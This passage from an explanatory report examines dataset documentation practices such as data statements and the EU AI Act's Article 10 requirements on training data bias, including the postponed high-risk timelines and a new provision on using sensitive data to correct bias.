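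McMillan-Major and colleagues tested the data statement format at a three-day online workshop in 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets to document. They used the feedback to clarify the questions and write a guide. The workshop shows that people who cared enough to attend could complete a data statement, but it doesn't show that busy developers will do so.

There is little evidence that documenting datasets makes systems work better for underserved groups. McMillan-Major and colleagues report that researchers have used data statements to find gaps in existing collections, and they cite research in which datasheets helped make developers aware of ethical problems, but neither finding shows that a system later improved. A trial could give some teams a documented dataset and others the same dataset without documentation, then compare the error rates of the systems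 they build. A good result would still depend on the teams having other data to use, because a statement that a corpus contains almost no AAE is of little use to a developer who can't get any.

### The European duty on training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data and how to address them. Training and testing datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The article emphasizes systems whose output influences their later input, such as a hiring program trained on applicants whom an earlier version selected.

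The duty depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* lists as high-risk software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. An ordinary dictation app isn't on the list, but the same speech recogniser would probably come under the rules if it were part of a system that screens job interviews.

The duty hasn't started yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

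The amendment also addresses the problem that developers often can't check for racial bias without data on race. A new Article 4a, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for narrow limits of this kind in January, as the National Law Review reported. The article doesn't oblige anyone to state their race.

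Article 10 sets no maximum difference in error rates. Training data with equal hours of each Irish dialect might look representative, yet the recogniser would still be less accurate for Ulster speakers. The strictness of the duty will therefore depend on which measures against bias regulators accept as appropriate. Technical standards should help to settle this, because a system built to an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.
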